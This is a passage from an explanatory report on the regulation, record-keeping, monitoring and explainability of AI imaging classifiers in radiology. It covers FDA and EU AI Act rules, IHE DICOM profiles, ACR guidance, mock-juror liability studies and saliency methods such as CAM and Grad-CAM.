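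These rules give makers of text-based programs an incentive to explain their advice, because they can avoid device regulation by showing users the basis for it. The maker of an imaging classifier gains no exemption by doing the same. It has to satisfy the FDA that its product works, but it can do so without making any individual result explainable.

### Clearance on performance evidence

Most imaging software reaches the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

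The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what the agency would like to see in these applications. It is a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalizing it was among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

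Manufacturers can test a classifier alone by comparing its outputs with a reference standard, or they can run a reader study, in which clinicians interpret images with and without the software. Reader studies are typically the main evidence for software that helps clinicians interpret images. They measure whether clinicians perform better with the software, and a black-box model can pass them as easily as an interpretable one.

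The FDA recommends several precautions that would help against the problems in the previous section. Manufacturers should fix their analysis plan before the study begins. The people who establish the reference standard should not see the software's output, and the developers should not see the test data. Manufacturers should report results with confidence intervals, and separately by patient group, hospital site and type of equipment. A comparison between scanners could expose a network that relies on one manufacturer's images, but not one that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs, unless somebody thought to treat drains as a confounding factor.

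The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor images before analyzing them. Suppose 100 patients with a skin disease each photograph their skin, and an app rejects 20 of the photographs as too blurry. If it finds the disease in 76 of the other 80, its reported sensitivity could be 95%. But some of the rejected photographs may have been sharp pictures of difficult cases. The agency recommends a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected case as an error, which lowers the sensitivity to 76%. A clinician who sees only the 95% figure would not know that the app gave no result for a fifth of the patients.

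### What the labeling should tell a clinician

In US law, "labeling" includes manuals and other material that accompanies a device. In the draft guidance, the FDA recommends that labeling state that the product uses AI, what the output means, and what kind of images the software needs. The labeling should describe the data behind the model, including their source, which patients they covered, and how experts decided the correct answers. It should also report the model's performance and known limitations. For example, when the software suggests a rare form of a disease, a clinician would benefit from knowing if few patients in the training data had it.

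The performance figures could include sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, though the predictive values apply only to hospitals with a similar disease prevalence. If a hospital can choose between thresholds, the draft guidance recommends that the labeling give the performance at each one and explain how a user can tell which is active. Without this information, a clinician can't tell what score a positive result represents.

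The FDA does not recommend that every device explain its individual results. It acknowledges that models can be opaque and can rely on correlations that may not correspond to plausible biological mechanisms. It lists heat maps among the features users might be able to switch on or off. The agency says such tools can increase a user's confidence in an output, but badly designed ones "could also significantly mislead users". It therefore wants manufacturers to validate them through "appropriate testing". This wording does not specify whether the tests must cover faithfulness to the model or only how well users understand the display.

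### Versions, records and monitoring

To reconstruct a result, an investigator needs to know which version of the software produced it. Under the FDA's draft guidance, manufacturers should describe how they will record the version or state of the device used for each patient in a validation study. The labeling recommendations contain nothing similar for ordinary care. A new version needs a new unique device identifier, but the identifier helps an investigator only if someone stored it with the patient's result.

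Version records are especially important because authorized software can change. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future modifications. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those modifications without seeking approval for each one. A hospital's classifier may therefore differ between June and December under the same authorization.

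Even unchanged software can become less accurate if the patients or the scanners change. The FDA notes that users may not notice the decline, particularly in highly automated processes. Errors in predictions of future disease can also be hard to spot, because the doctor who sees the prediction may not be the one who later finds out whether it came true.

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but these reports depend on somebody connecting the harm to the device. A monitoring plan would look for a decline in performance before anyone makes that connection, by tracking changes in the images, the patients, disease prevalence and how people use the software. The FDA encourages such plans but generally does not require them for 510(k) devices, unless the rules for that type of device do. It can make a plan a condition of full premarket approval.

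To find better methods, the FDA asked manufacturers and others in September 2025 how they measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in practice, according to Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices*. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* reported the agency's view that tests on past data can establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how software behaves in a changing environment. Clearance is therefore evidence that a classifier worked in a particular test, and a hospital needs more recent evidence to know that it still works.

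### What the public can read

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorizes. These summaries are often the only official account of a product's testing that a hospital can read before buying it. The agency's draft guidance recommends that they describe the type of model, the data behind it, and how the manufacturer kept test data independent and will update the model. The agency suggests but does not require a model card, which is a short standardized fact sheet.

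Public summaries of FDA-authorized AI devices have often omitted basic details of how the devices were tested. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed the summaries of 130 devices authorized between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use existing data. For 93, there was no publicly reported evaluation at more than one site, so a hospital could not tell whether the device worked outside the site where it was tested. The summaries of 59 devices did not give the number of patients or images in the test, and the median among the rest was 300. Only 17 reported that the evaluation had considered how performance differed between demographic groups.

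A later analysis, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), scored 1,012 summaries on a 17-point scale for disclosing details of the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3, and more than half of the summaries reported no performance metric. Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA and its partners published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021.

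Neither analysis rules out that the missing tests were done. Manufacturers submit confidential material that the summaries omit, and the FDA's reviewers may have seen the numbers. But radiologists cannot use evidence that only the regulator has seen, so they may have to ask the manufacturer or test a product locally to find out how often it is right in patients like their own.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

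Most AI devices the FDA has authorized do not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Generative models produce new content, such as text or images, rather than choosing from a fixed set of labels. This makes them harder to test, because two differently worded reports can both be correct, and a fluent report can contain an invented finding.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, and the agency left open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* counted 26 questions for the public in the paper and judged that its ideas for controls after a product goes on sale might need new legal powers.

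The FDA's discussion paper outlines a way to rate risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting on its own, and by how much harm an incorrect output could cause. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, noted that the FDA had not said how much evidence each level of risk would require.

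The FDA's proposal for testing before sale draws on how physicians train and qualify. A product would first undergo benchmark tests and then "clinical confirmation" that it performs as intended. This is another way to establish whether outputs are correct, but a good benchmark score doesn't provide the justification for a diagnosis that a supervisor can ask a trainee doctor to give.

The discussion paper also raises a problem that affects audit trails. Many generative products rely on another company's foundation model, which that company might update without the device manufacturer noticing. Covington reported that the FDA asked how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to such updates. The agency also suggested voluntary "master files", through which a foundation model's developer would give information directly to the FDA. A device manufacturer could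 then refer to a file with the developer's permission. This would help the regulator, but clinicians would not necessarily see the information.

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for strong monitoring afterwards. This would make a hospital's records much more important, because monitoring would have to catch errors that earlier testing had not ruled out. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington warned in August that formal policy could take months or years, but Taylor reported in October that drafting guidance on generative AI was a top priority for fiscal 2027.

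### Two European laws for one classifier

In the European Union, an imaging classifier comes under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk levels, and moves higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Before a product in class IIa or higher goes on sale, the manufacturer must undergo assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that governments designate for the purpose. The manufacturer must also provide a clinical evaluation and instructions for use, and keep monitoring the product once it is on sale.

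Public disclosure is narrower than in the United States. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in class III, the highest-risk class, so manufacturers of class IIa or IIb imaging classifiers do not have to write one.

The AI Act builds on this system by classing an AI product as "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. That covers most diagnostic imaging software. The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a separate approval, and one set of technical documents can serve both laws.

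### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and monitor its everyday operation. This is a more direct requirement for an audit trail than anything in the FDA's draft guidance on labeling.

The Act does not list what a medical log must contain. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, it requires the log to include the times of use, the database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The manufacturer of a chest X-ray classifier has to work out what level of traceability suits the product's purpose. An engineer could reconstruct a result from a log of the image identifier, model version, threshold and score, but not from one that held only times and error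 messages. The Act's wording leaves unclear whether a log of only times and error messages would comply.

Log retention is another weak point. Article 19 requires manufacturers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for "deployers", which here means hospitals and clinics. Other laws can change the period. If a classifier misses a small lung tumor in March and the hospital keeps the log for only six months, the record of what the software did will be gone by the time another doctor finds the tumor the following spring. The manufacturer must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market, but that documentation describes the system in general, not what it did with one scan.

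Logs would also contain little about the clinician, because the Act requires automatic records of the system's events but does not specifically require anyone to record whether the radiologist agreed with the result. Hospitals have to rely on their own procedures and professional standards for that.

### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose and accuracy, the circumstances that could create risks, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Where relevant, they must also describe how to collect and interpret the logs.

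The article also requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A manufacturer whose product generates heat maps would need to describe them. It is much less clear that a manufacturer without an explanation tool would have to build one. The general duty of transparency supports a stricter reading, since a user might be unable to interpret some outputs without an explanation. But a manufacturer could reply that good performance figures and a clear definition of the score are enough.

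Under Article 14, manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system should be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and decide to ignore or reverse that output. They should also stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

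These duties protect a radiologist's freedom to disagree with the software, but they don't help the radiologist decide when to disagree. If a classifier gives a scan a high score because of the hospital's marker, and nothing on the screen shows this, the radiologist is free to override the result but has no particular reason to.

### Whether a patient can demand an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions, but only those based on high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Imaging classifiers are normally high-risk because they are medical devices, which the Act handles through a different list, Annex I. A patient therefore has no Article 86 right to an explanation of a diagnosis based on software that is high-risk only as a medical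 device.

Emergency care may be an exception, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. Software that moves a suspected brain hemorrhage to the top of a radiologist's queue looks similar, although one could argue that it sorts scans rather than patients. If Article 86 applied, the hospital would have to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which is different from explaining how the pixels of a scan produced a score of 0.62.

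The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, also lets patients ask for meaningful information about the logic of decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a dispute about automated credit scoring. It held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in a form the person could understand, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

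In most hospitals a doctor makes the diagnosis, so the right would usually not apply. But in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A patient might argue that a radiologist who almost always accepts the software's result relies on it just as strongly. The radiologist would answer that they also examined the scan, and a good record of that examination would make this much easier to defend.

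### When the European duties begin

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act applies its high-risk rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would postpone them. The rules would then start 12 months after the Commission confirmed that supporting material such as technical standards was available, and on 2 August 2028 at the latest. The 2027 date holds unless an amending regulation replaces it, which manufacturers and hospitals can check in the current consolidated text of Article 113. In December 2026, on either timetable, the duties in Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26 do not yet apply to a classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

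A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 could matter more than the delay. It would revise the Medical Device Regulation and move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly. The logging and oversight duties described above would then no longer apply to imaging software automatically, though the Commission could introduce similar requirements through device law.

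The Act generally covers high-risk systems already on sale before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly after it. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. Two hospitals could therefore use similar classifiers, only one of which has to meet the logging requirements.

The table compares the rules according to what each would tell someone about a single result.

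| Rule | Is the output correct? | What did the system do? | Why did it do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US independent-review criterion | Asks for validation results | Asks for the inputs | Asks for key variables, but gives image analysis no exemption |
| FDA device review | Requires evidence of performance across a test group | Identifies the authorized product | Does not require reasons for individual results |
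| FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | Recommends accuracy by group and threshold | Recommends showing the active threshold; covers per-patient version records only in studies | Treats explanation tools as optional and wants manufacturers to test them |
| FDA discussion paper, August 2026 | Suggests benchmarks, clinical confirmation and monitoring | Asks how to detect changes to foundation models | Proposes no duty to explain each result |
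| EU Medical Device Regulation | Requires clinical evaluation and monitoring | Requires technical documents on the product | Gives patients no right to an explanation |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (not yet in force for devices) | Logs can support later checks | Require automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Do not require reasons in the logs |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (not yet in force for devices) | Require accuracy figures and known limitations | Require instructions for using the logs, where relevant | Require interpretable output, but no specific explanation method |
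| AI Act, Article 86 | Does not address accuracy | Covers the AI system's role in a decision | Covers the decision's main elements, but normally excludes medical devices |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Does not test diagnostic accuracy | Covers the procedure behind an automated decision | Covers the logic, but usually not when a doctor decides |

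## What hospitals record about each AI result

Hospitals keep records of every scan so that staff can find the image, bill for it and show who opened it. To work out what a classifier did with the scan, an investigator also needs the software version, the score and the radiologist's response. Technical standards cover much of this, but they omit some of the most useful items, and manufacturers don't always follow them.

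### One chest X-ray, from scanner to report

Suppose a patient has a chest X-ray at a hospital that uses a pneumonia classifier. The scanner saves the image in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The file's header contains the patient's details, the time, the type of examination and a unique identifier for the image. An accession number links the image to the doctor's order. Later records have to include these identifiers so that staff can tell which image each record is about.

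A routing rule determines whether the image goes to the classifier. For example, it might forward frontal chest X-rays of adults and hold back those of children. If a technologist enters the wrong body part, the classifier may never receive the image.

The model server then analyzes the image and returns a result. *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) is one specification for storing that result. It is a profile, a set of detailed rules for connecting medical software, written by the organization Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE). Under this profile, the server creates a DICOM structured report, a file of coded entries that other programs can read. The file must give the manufacturer, product name, software version and a device identifier that should change with every update. A negative result gets its own code, so a radiologist can distinguish a film with no sign of pneumonia from one the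 software never analyzed.

The profile includes a worked example for a portable chest X-ray and a fictional product, PneumoScan version 3.1.202006. The examination takes place at 15:45 and the analysis starts about seven minutes later. The structured report contains the finding, its location in the upper right lung, the identifier of the source image and a link to an optional heat map. In a second example, for a CT scan, the pneumonia result has version 3.1.202008 but its heat map has 3.1.202006, which is probably a mistake.

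The score may be missing. IHE's committee answered "Don't know" to the question of how algorithms should encode their confidence in a result, and described the matter as ongoing research. A structured report that records "pneumonia" without a confidence score such as 0.62 can therefore still meet the profile's requirements.

The image archive stores the result alongside the X-ray for a period set by local policy. The result's form depends on the product. According to Siemens Healthineers' *DICOM Conformance Statement AI-Rad Companion Chest X-ray VB10A* (2023), that product generates a structured report, a set of annotations to display over the image, and a "secondary capture", much like a screenshot, which people can read easily but other software can't reliably search for findings. Radiology Today's *Imaging Informatics* reported that some vendors still deliver results in nonstandard forms.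 An IHE working sheet counts 13 vendors that tested the AI Results profile between 2022 and 2025, and the profile had not reached its final version by early 2026.

When the radiologist opens the examination, the archive adds an entry to its access log, the part of the audit trail that shows who opened which patient data. The entry might show that a radiologist's account opened the X-ray at 16:10, but not whether the radiologist looked at the AI result or what they thought of it. The security rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data, but it does not specify what they must keep about a classifier's result.

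A newer profile still in trial use, IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), was written to record the radiologist's response to AI findings. The radiologist's software can mark each finding as accepted, modified or rejected, and can add findings that the AI missed. Separate codes mark findings that nobody assessed and findings that the radiologist could not judge. The file includes the name of the person responsible and the time. Rejected results disappear from ordinary clinical view, but authorized staff can still retrieve them.

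Finally, the radiologist signs a written report. The AI Results profile does not change how radiologists write reports, so following it does not ensure that the report mentions the software. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) lists four profiles for the whole path: the two described here, one for assigning AI tasks, and one for the reporting software.

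### A sample decision record

A decision record is the part of an audit trail that links one output to its image, model version, settings, reader and final report. The table shows an invented record for the patient with a cough and the likely source of each item.

| Field | Example entry | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Image identifier | Frontal film, accession number 70815 | DICOM header |
| Model version | Pneumonia classifier 2.3.1 | AI Results structured report |
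| Threshold | 0.50 | Manufacturer's settings, if the hospital saves them |
| Raw score | 0.62, displayed as "pneumonia" | Model server, if it keeps scores |
| Time | Analyzed at 15:52, opened at 16:10 | Structured report and access log |
| Who saw it | Dr. A, radiologist | Access log or assessment file |
| What they did | Rejected the finding | Assessment file |
| Final report | "No evidence of pneumonia", signed at 16:18 | Reporting system |
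| Later outcome | CT two days later showed pneumonia | Patient's record, usually linked by hand |

This record shows nearly everything the system did. An investigator can see that the classifier analyzed the right film, that its score was fairly close to the threshold, and that Dr. A overruled it within eight minutes of opening the examination.

Only the last field gives evidence of whether the output was correct, and that evidence isn't conclusive. The classifier may have detected an early pneumonia that Dr. A missed, or the infection may have developed in the two days between the scans. A hospital would need many such outcomes to learn how often the classifier is right.

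None of the fields records why the film scored 0.62. The entries would be the same whether the network had responded to a cloudy patch of lung or to the hospital's marker in the corner. Adding a heat map to the record would preserve what the radiologist saw, but it would not establish whether the map accurately reflected what the model had used.

*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a paper on software for prostate biopsies, proposes a similar record that also includes whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI result and why they accepted or rejected that result. If Dr. A had written "old scarring" as the reason, a reviewer could look for other patients in whom the classifier might have confused scars with pneumonia. The entry would explain Dr. A's decision but not how the classifier reached its result. IHE's list of assessment codes has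 no code for reasons.

### What makes a result impossible to reconstruct

Software updates are a common risk to the accuracy of these records. Suppose the manufacturer replaces version 2.3.1 on its own servers in July, but the hospital's records still give the old number. An engineer who reruns a March film in September gets a score of 0.48 with the new version and wrongly concludes that the original alert was a malfunction. Even an accurate version number is of limited use if the manufacturer no longer has a working copy of that version.

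If the archive keeps only the label "negative" and discards the score, nobody can tell whether the classifier gave a film 0.49 or 0.02. A hospital considering a lower threshold needs the scores to work out how many missed cases the change would have caught. The scores also matter after an update, because they can drift downwards for months before any labels change.

The third gap is that the record may not show whether the radiologist considered the AI result. If the classifier returned "pneumonia" and the signed report says there was none, the radiologist may have studied the result and rejected it, or may never have noticed it. A rejected result might call for better software, and an overlooked one for a clearer display. The assessment profile can record which happened, but only if radiologists take the time to mark findings. IHE's performance-monitoring scenario counts a finding as accepted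 unless someone marks it as wrong, so a finding the radiologist ignored can look like one they confirmed.

### What the American College of Radiology asks for

In May 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for US radiologists, approved national guidance on managing imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The guidance, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, is an educational document, and its preamble cautions against using it in court to establish a legal standard of care.

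It recommends that each practice form a governance group with at least one physician who uses the software, and keep an up-to-date inventory of its AI models. The documentation for each model should include:

- the version, deployment date and intended purpose
- the manufacturer's instructions for use
- the results of local acceptance testing, which is the hospital's own test on its own patients' images
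- the routing rules, including which patients and scans the model should not receive
- training logs for users, and monitoring data
- contacts at the manufacturer and for the clinician who championed the model

An inventory like this would help reconstruct the sample result because it records which version the hospital was running in March and which films the routing rule excluded. But it describes the model in general, and the parameter does not similarly list what to store for each patient's result. The parameter does state that systems should log the data AI tools access and that the logs should be auditable.

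The college says manufacturers should supply release notes and version information, and should warn customers before deploying a new version. It only encourages them to provide "model explainability", confidence scores where regulation allows them, the reasons for rejecting an image, and information about which images or text the model used. A radiologist would learn more from the last two items about what the system did than about why it reached its answer.

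The parameter also recommends that only physicians who can accurately judge whether an output is true use the technology. This standard is reasonable for a hip fracture, but it is hard to see how anyone could meet it for a five-year cancer risk score.

### Outputs that nobody used

The American College of Radiology advises practices not to communicate or permanently store AI outputs unless a qualified physician has incorporated them into the normal reporting workflow. This advice seems to conflict with the argument for keeping a full record. In the sample case, Dr. A rejected an alert that may have been right. If the hospital deleted the alert, a later investigator would find an ordinary missed pneumonia and no sign that the software had flagged it.

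The advice still has good reasons behind it, because patients and other doctors can read much of what a hospital files and may not know how unreliable an unreviewed alert is. In the earlier example, where 1% of patients had the disease, 99 of 108 positive results were wrong. Filing them all as findings would put a false "pneumonia" in 99 patients' records, and a doctor in a hurry might treat some of those patients for it.

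The parameter doesn't specify whether its advice on "storage" covers only the patient's medical record or every system, and it leaves retention and deletion to each organization's policy. If the advice covers only the medical record, a hospital can follow it and still keep rejected outputs in a separate technical log. If it covers every system, the hospital will struggle to monitor how often physicians override the AI, which the same document suggests practices do.

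Hiding rejected results without deleting them, as IHE's assessment profile does, looks like the better solution. Ordinary users would not see the false alerts, but quality reviewers could still count them. Hospitals would still have a legal worry, because a patient's lawyer might obtain the hidden file.

### How a recorded AI result affects jurors

Bernstein and colleagues tested how much such a file might matter in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a hypothetical radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells radiology software. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had caught the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The table combines figures from AZmed's article and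 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) to show the share of participants who sided with the patient in four of the five versions.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
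| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants were much more likely to find against the radiologist when the record showed that the radiologist had overruled an AI alert. An AI result that agreed with the radiologist gave little protection compared with using no AI, and the small differences were not statistically significant. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein calls the effect of an overruled alert an "AI penalty".

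In the fifth version, the AI flagged the abnormality, but participants learned that half of its positive results were wrong. The share who sided with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, slightly below the level with no AI. Participants apparently accepted that a radiologist can reasonably overrule software with so many false alarms.

A follow-up experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026 varied when a radiologist read a scan relative to seeing the AI result. Nearly 300 mock jurors all considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. In one version the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI result, and in the other they read it both before and after. Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, according to Penn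 State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). To prove that they had read the scan twice, a real radiologist would need a record of their first opinion, timestamped before the AI result appeared on the screen, but the sample record has no field for this.

These experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, see far more evidence and discuss the case with each other. AJMC (2026) noted that the follow-up can't predict real outcomes, and that nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a court would do, but they show that hospitals may have an incentive to delete rejected alerts. They also show the value of knowing the software's error rate, which a hospital can present only if somebody has measured it.

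### Testing and monitoring at the hospital

For local acceptance testing, the American College of Radiology recommends that a practice's own experts agree in advance on what counts as acceptable performance, then evaluate the model on local data. They can do this in a "sandbox", an environment with no connection to patient care, or with a small group of users. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a proposed framework for introducing radiology AI, recommends that a hospital first test the model offline on its own data, then run a limited trial before full deployment.

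The college does not set a sample size, and a precise estimate can require many X-rays. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of 100 pneumonias in a local test. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%, so the product could be disappointing or very good. If 1% of the hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, staff would have to review about 10,000 consecutive films to find those 100 cases, and would need a trustworthy diagnosis for each. Smaller tests can still reveal gross failures, such as a classifier that can't handle images from one of the hospital's scanners.

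Monitoring has to continue after the test, but practice seems to lag behind the advice. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not yet monitoring AI, largely because many of their projects were still at an early stage. A fairly common method was to compare AI results with radiology reports retrospectively, by hand. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) described work at the Mayo Clinic, which had released 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019. Even there, the team had only recently increased its focus on monitoring and found few published accounts of practical experience.

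### Assess-AI and the limits of agreement

The American College of Radiology runs a national registry, Assess-AI, that automatically compares AI results with radiology reports. It covers about a dozen uses, including detecting brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and misplaced tubes (American College of Radiology, 2026).

*Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) lists the minimum data that a hospital must send to the registry for each result, including the examination's accession number, the AI result, the product and the software version at the time of analysis. These data can show that agreement fell after an update. They do not include the raw score or the threshold, so they may not show whether the fall came from a small shift near the threshold or from a much larger change.

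The hospital also sends the text of the radiologist's report after removing identifying details. A language model then extracts the finding. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* gives a sample prompt for classifying the report as either "positive" or "negative" for intracranial hemorrhage. A case counts as concordant if the report and the AI result are both positive or both negative. The college calls the extracted finding "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it.

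Hospitals can compare their concordance rate with the national rate for the same product and use. *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) explains how staff can trace discordant cases back to individual patients inside the hospital's network and look for a cause. This is probably the registry's greatest strength, because a sudden rise in disagreement might point to a new scanner or a faulty update long before anybody reports harm.

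A high concordance rate is weak evidence that the software works. If 50 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed and the radiologists find them all, a program that never flags anything still agrees with 950 reports, a concordance rate of 95%. If the radiologist and the AI both miss the same bleed, that also counts as agreement. When they disagree, the radiologist may be the one who is wrong.

The language model can also misread the report. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used nine models to look for brain bleeds in the written conclusions of 29,766 head CT reports, to evaluate a triage tool. The best two reached an AUC of only 0.78. Both were older models, and current ones would probably do better. But some reports don't fit a yes-or-no question, for example when an old bleed has almost disappeared.

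Perhaps the hardest problem to fix is that radiologists may see the AI result before writing their reports. If automation bias leads them to follow the software more often, agreement rises even though the software has not improved. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* measured agreement between radiologists and chest X-ray software at two UK hospital organizations, at ten points over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one and rose at the other. The researchers interpreted the rise as a possible sign of growing automation bias, but this is uncertain because they simulated the software's use by running it on past X-rays. The result still illustrates why a hospital shouldn't treat rising agreement as good news without checking some cases independently.

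One measure that IHE proposes leaves out rejected findings. It divides the number of accepted findings by the total number accepted or modified, so software with 80 accepted and 5 modified findings scores 94% whether radiologists rejected 10 other findings or 1,000. A companion measure counts rejections, but a hospital that used only the first could overlook many false alarms. IHE's codes also let a hospital record whether an assessment came from a person or from an automatic comparison with a report. This record would keep later readers from mistaking an automatic match for an expert's verdict.

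### Accreditation from 2027

On December 1, 2026, the college announced an accreditation program for radiology facilities that use AI. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the program will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027 and build on the practice parameter. The college will assess governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. Facilities will also have to keep an inventory of their AI products.

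The program follows ARCH-AI, a less formal recognition scheme that the college launched in 2024. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined the scheme. *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*, also in Radiology Business, reported that the college expected to retire it once accreditation was available.

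Accreditation could give hospitals a reason to do work they now tend to postpone, such as recording software versions and testing products on their own patients. The announced criteria concern how a hospital manages its AI, so a certificate would be evidence of careful oversight, not of the accuracy of any particular result. Accreditation will improve decision records more if assessors ask pilot sites to reconstruct a few real results than if they ask only for an inventory and a policy.

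## Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the result

A complete decision record can show that a classifier gave a film a score of 0.62, but not which part of the film raised the score. A saliency map is meant to show this with a heat map over the image, which marks the regions that most influenced the output according to some formula. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) reports that many large vendors of chest X-ray software use such methods to show users where a finding is. A radiologist who sees a red patch over the right lower lung will probably take it as the reason for the score. Whether that is justified depends on how the software calculates the patch.

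### Class activation maps in CheXNet

The last layers of CheXNet produce 1,024 small grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the film. To calculate its score, the network averages each grid, multiplies each average by a weight, and adds up the results and a constant called the bias.

A class activation map, or CAM, leaves out the averaging. Rajpurkar and colleagues multiplied each grid by its weight and then added the grids together cell by cell:

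M_c = Σₖ w_c,k · fₖ

Here fₖ is the kth feature map, and w_c,k is the weight that links it to finding c, such as pneumonia. The team then enlarged the result to the size of the image and overlaid it in color.

The map and the score come from the same grids and weights, so the average of the map's cells, plus the bias, equals z, the number that the sigmoid function converts to a probability. A score of 0.62 corresponds to a z of about 0.49. With a bias of zero, the cells of that film's map would average about 0.49, and the map would show where on the film this evidence lies.

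Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that such a map only rearranges the evidence in the score and does not measure anything independently. A radiologist who doubts the score therefore can't use the map as a second opinion. The map correctly shows where the final layer's evidence lies, but not how the earlier layers turned pixels into that evidence.

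### Grad-CAM, with a worked example

CAM works only if a network averages its last feature maps and passes the averages straight to the final layer of weights. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended CAM to a much wider range of convolutional networks, which build up features by scanning small filters across an image. It needs no retraining and estimates the weights from gradients instead of taking them from the final layer. A gradient measures how much the class score would change if one number in a feature map increased slightly.

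The method first averages the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight, α:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ,ᵢⱼ

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ)

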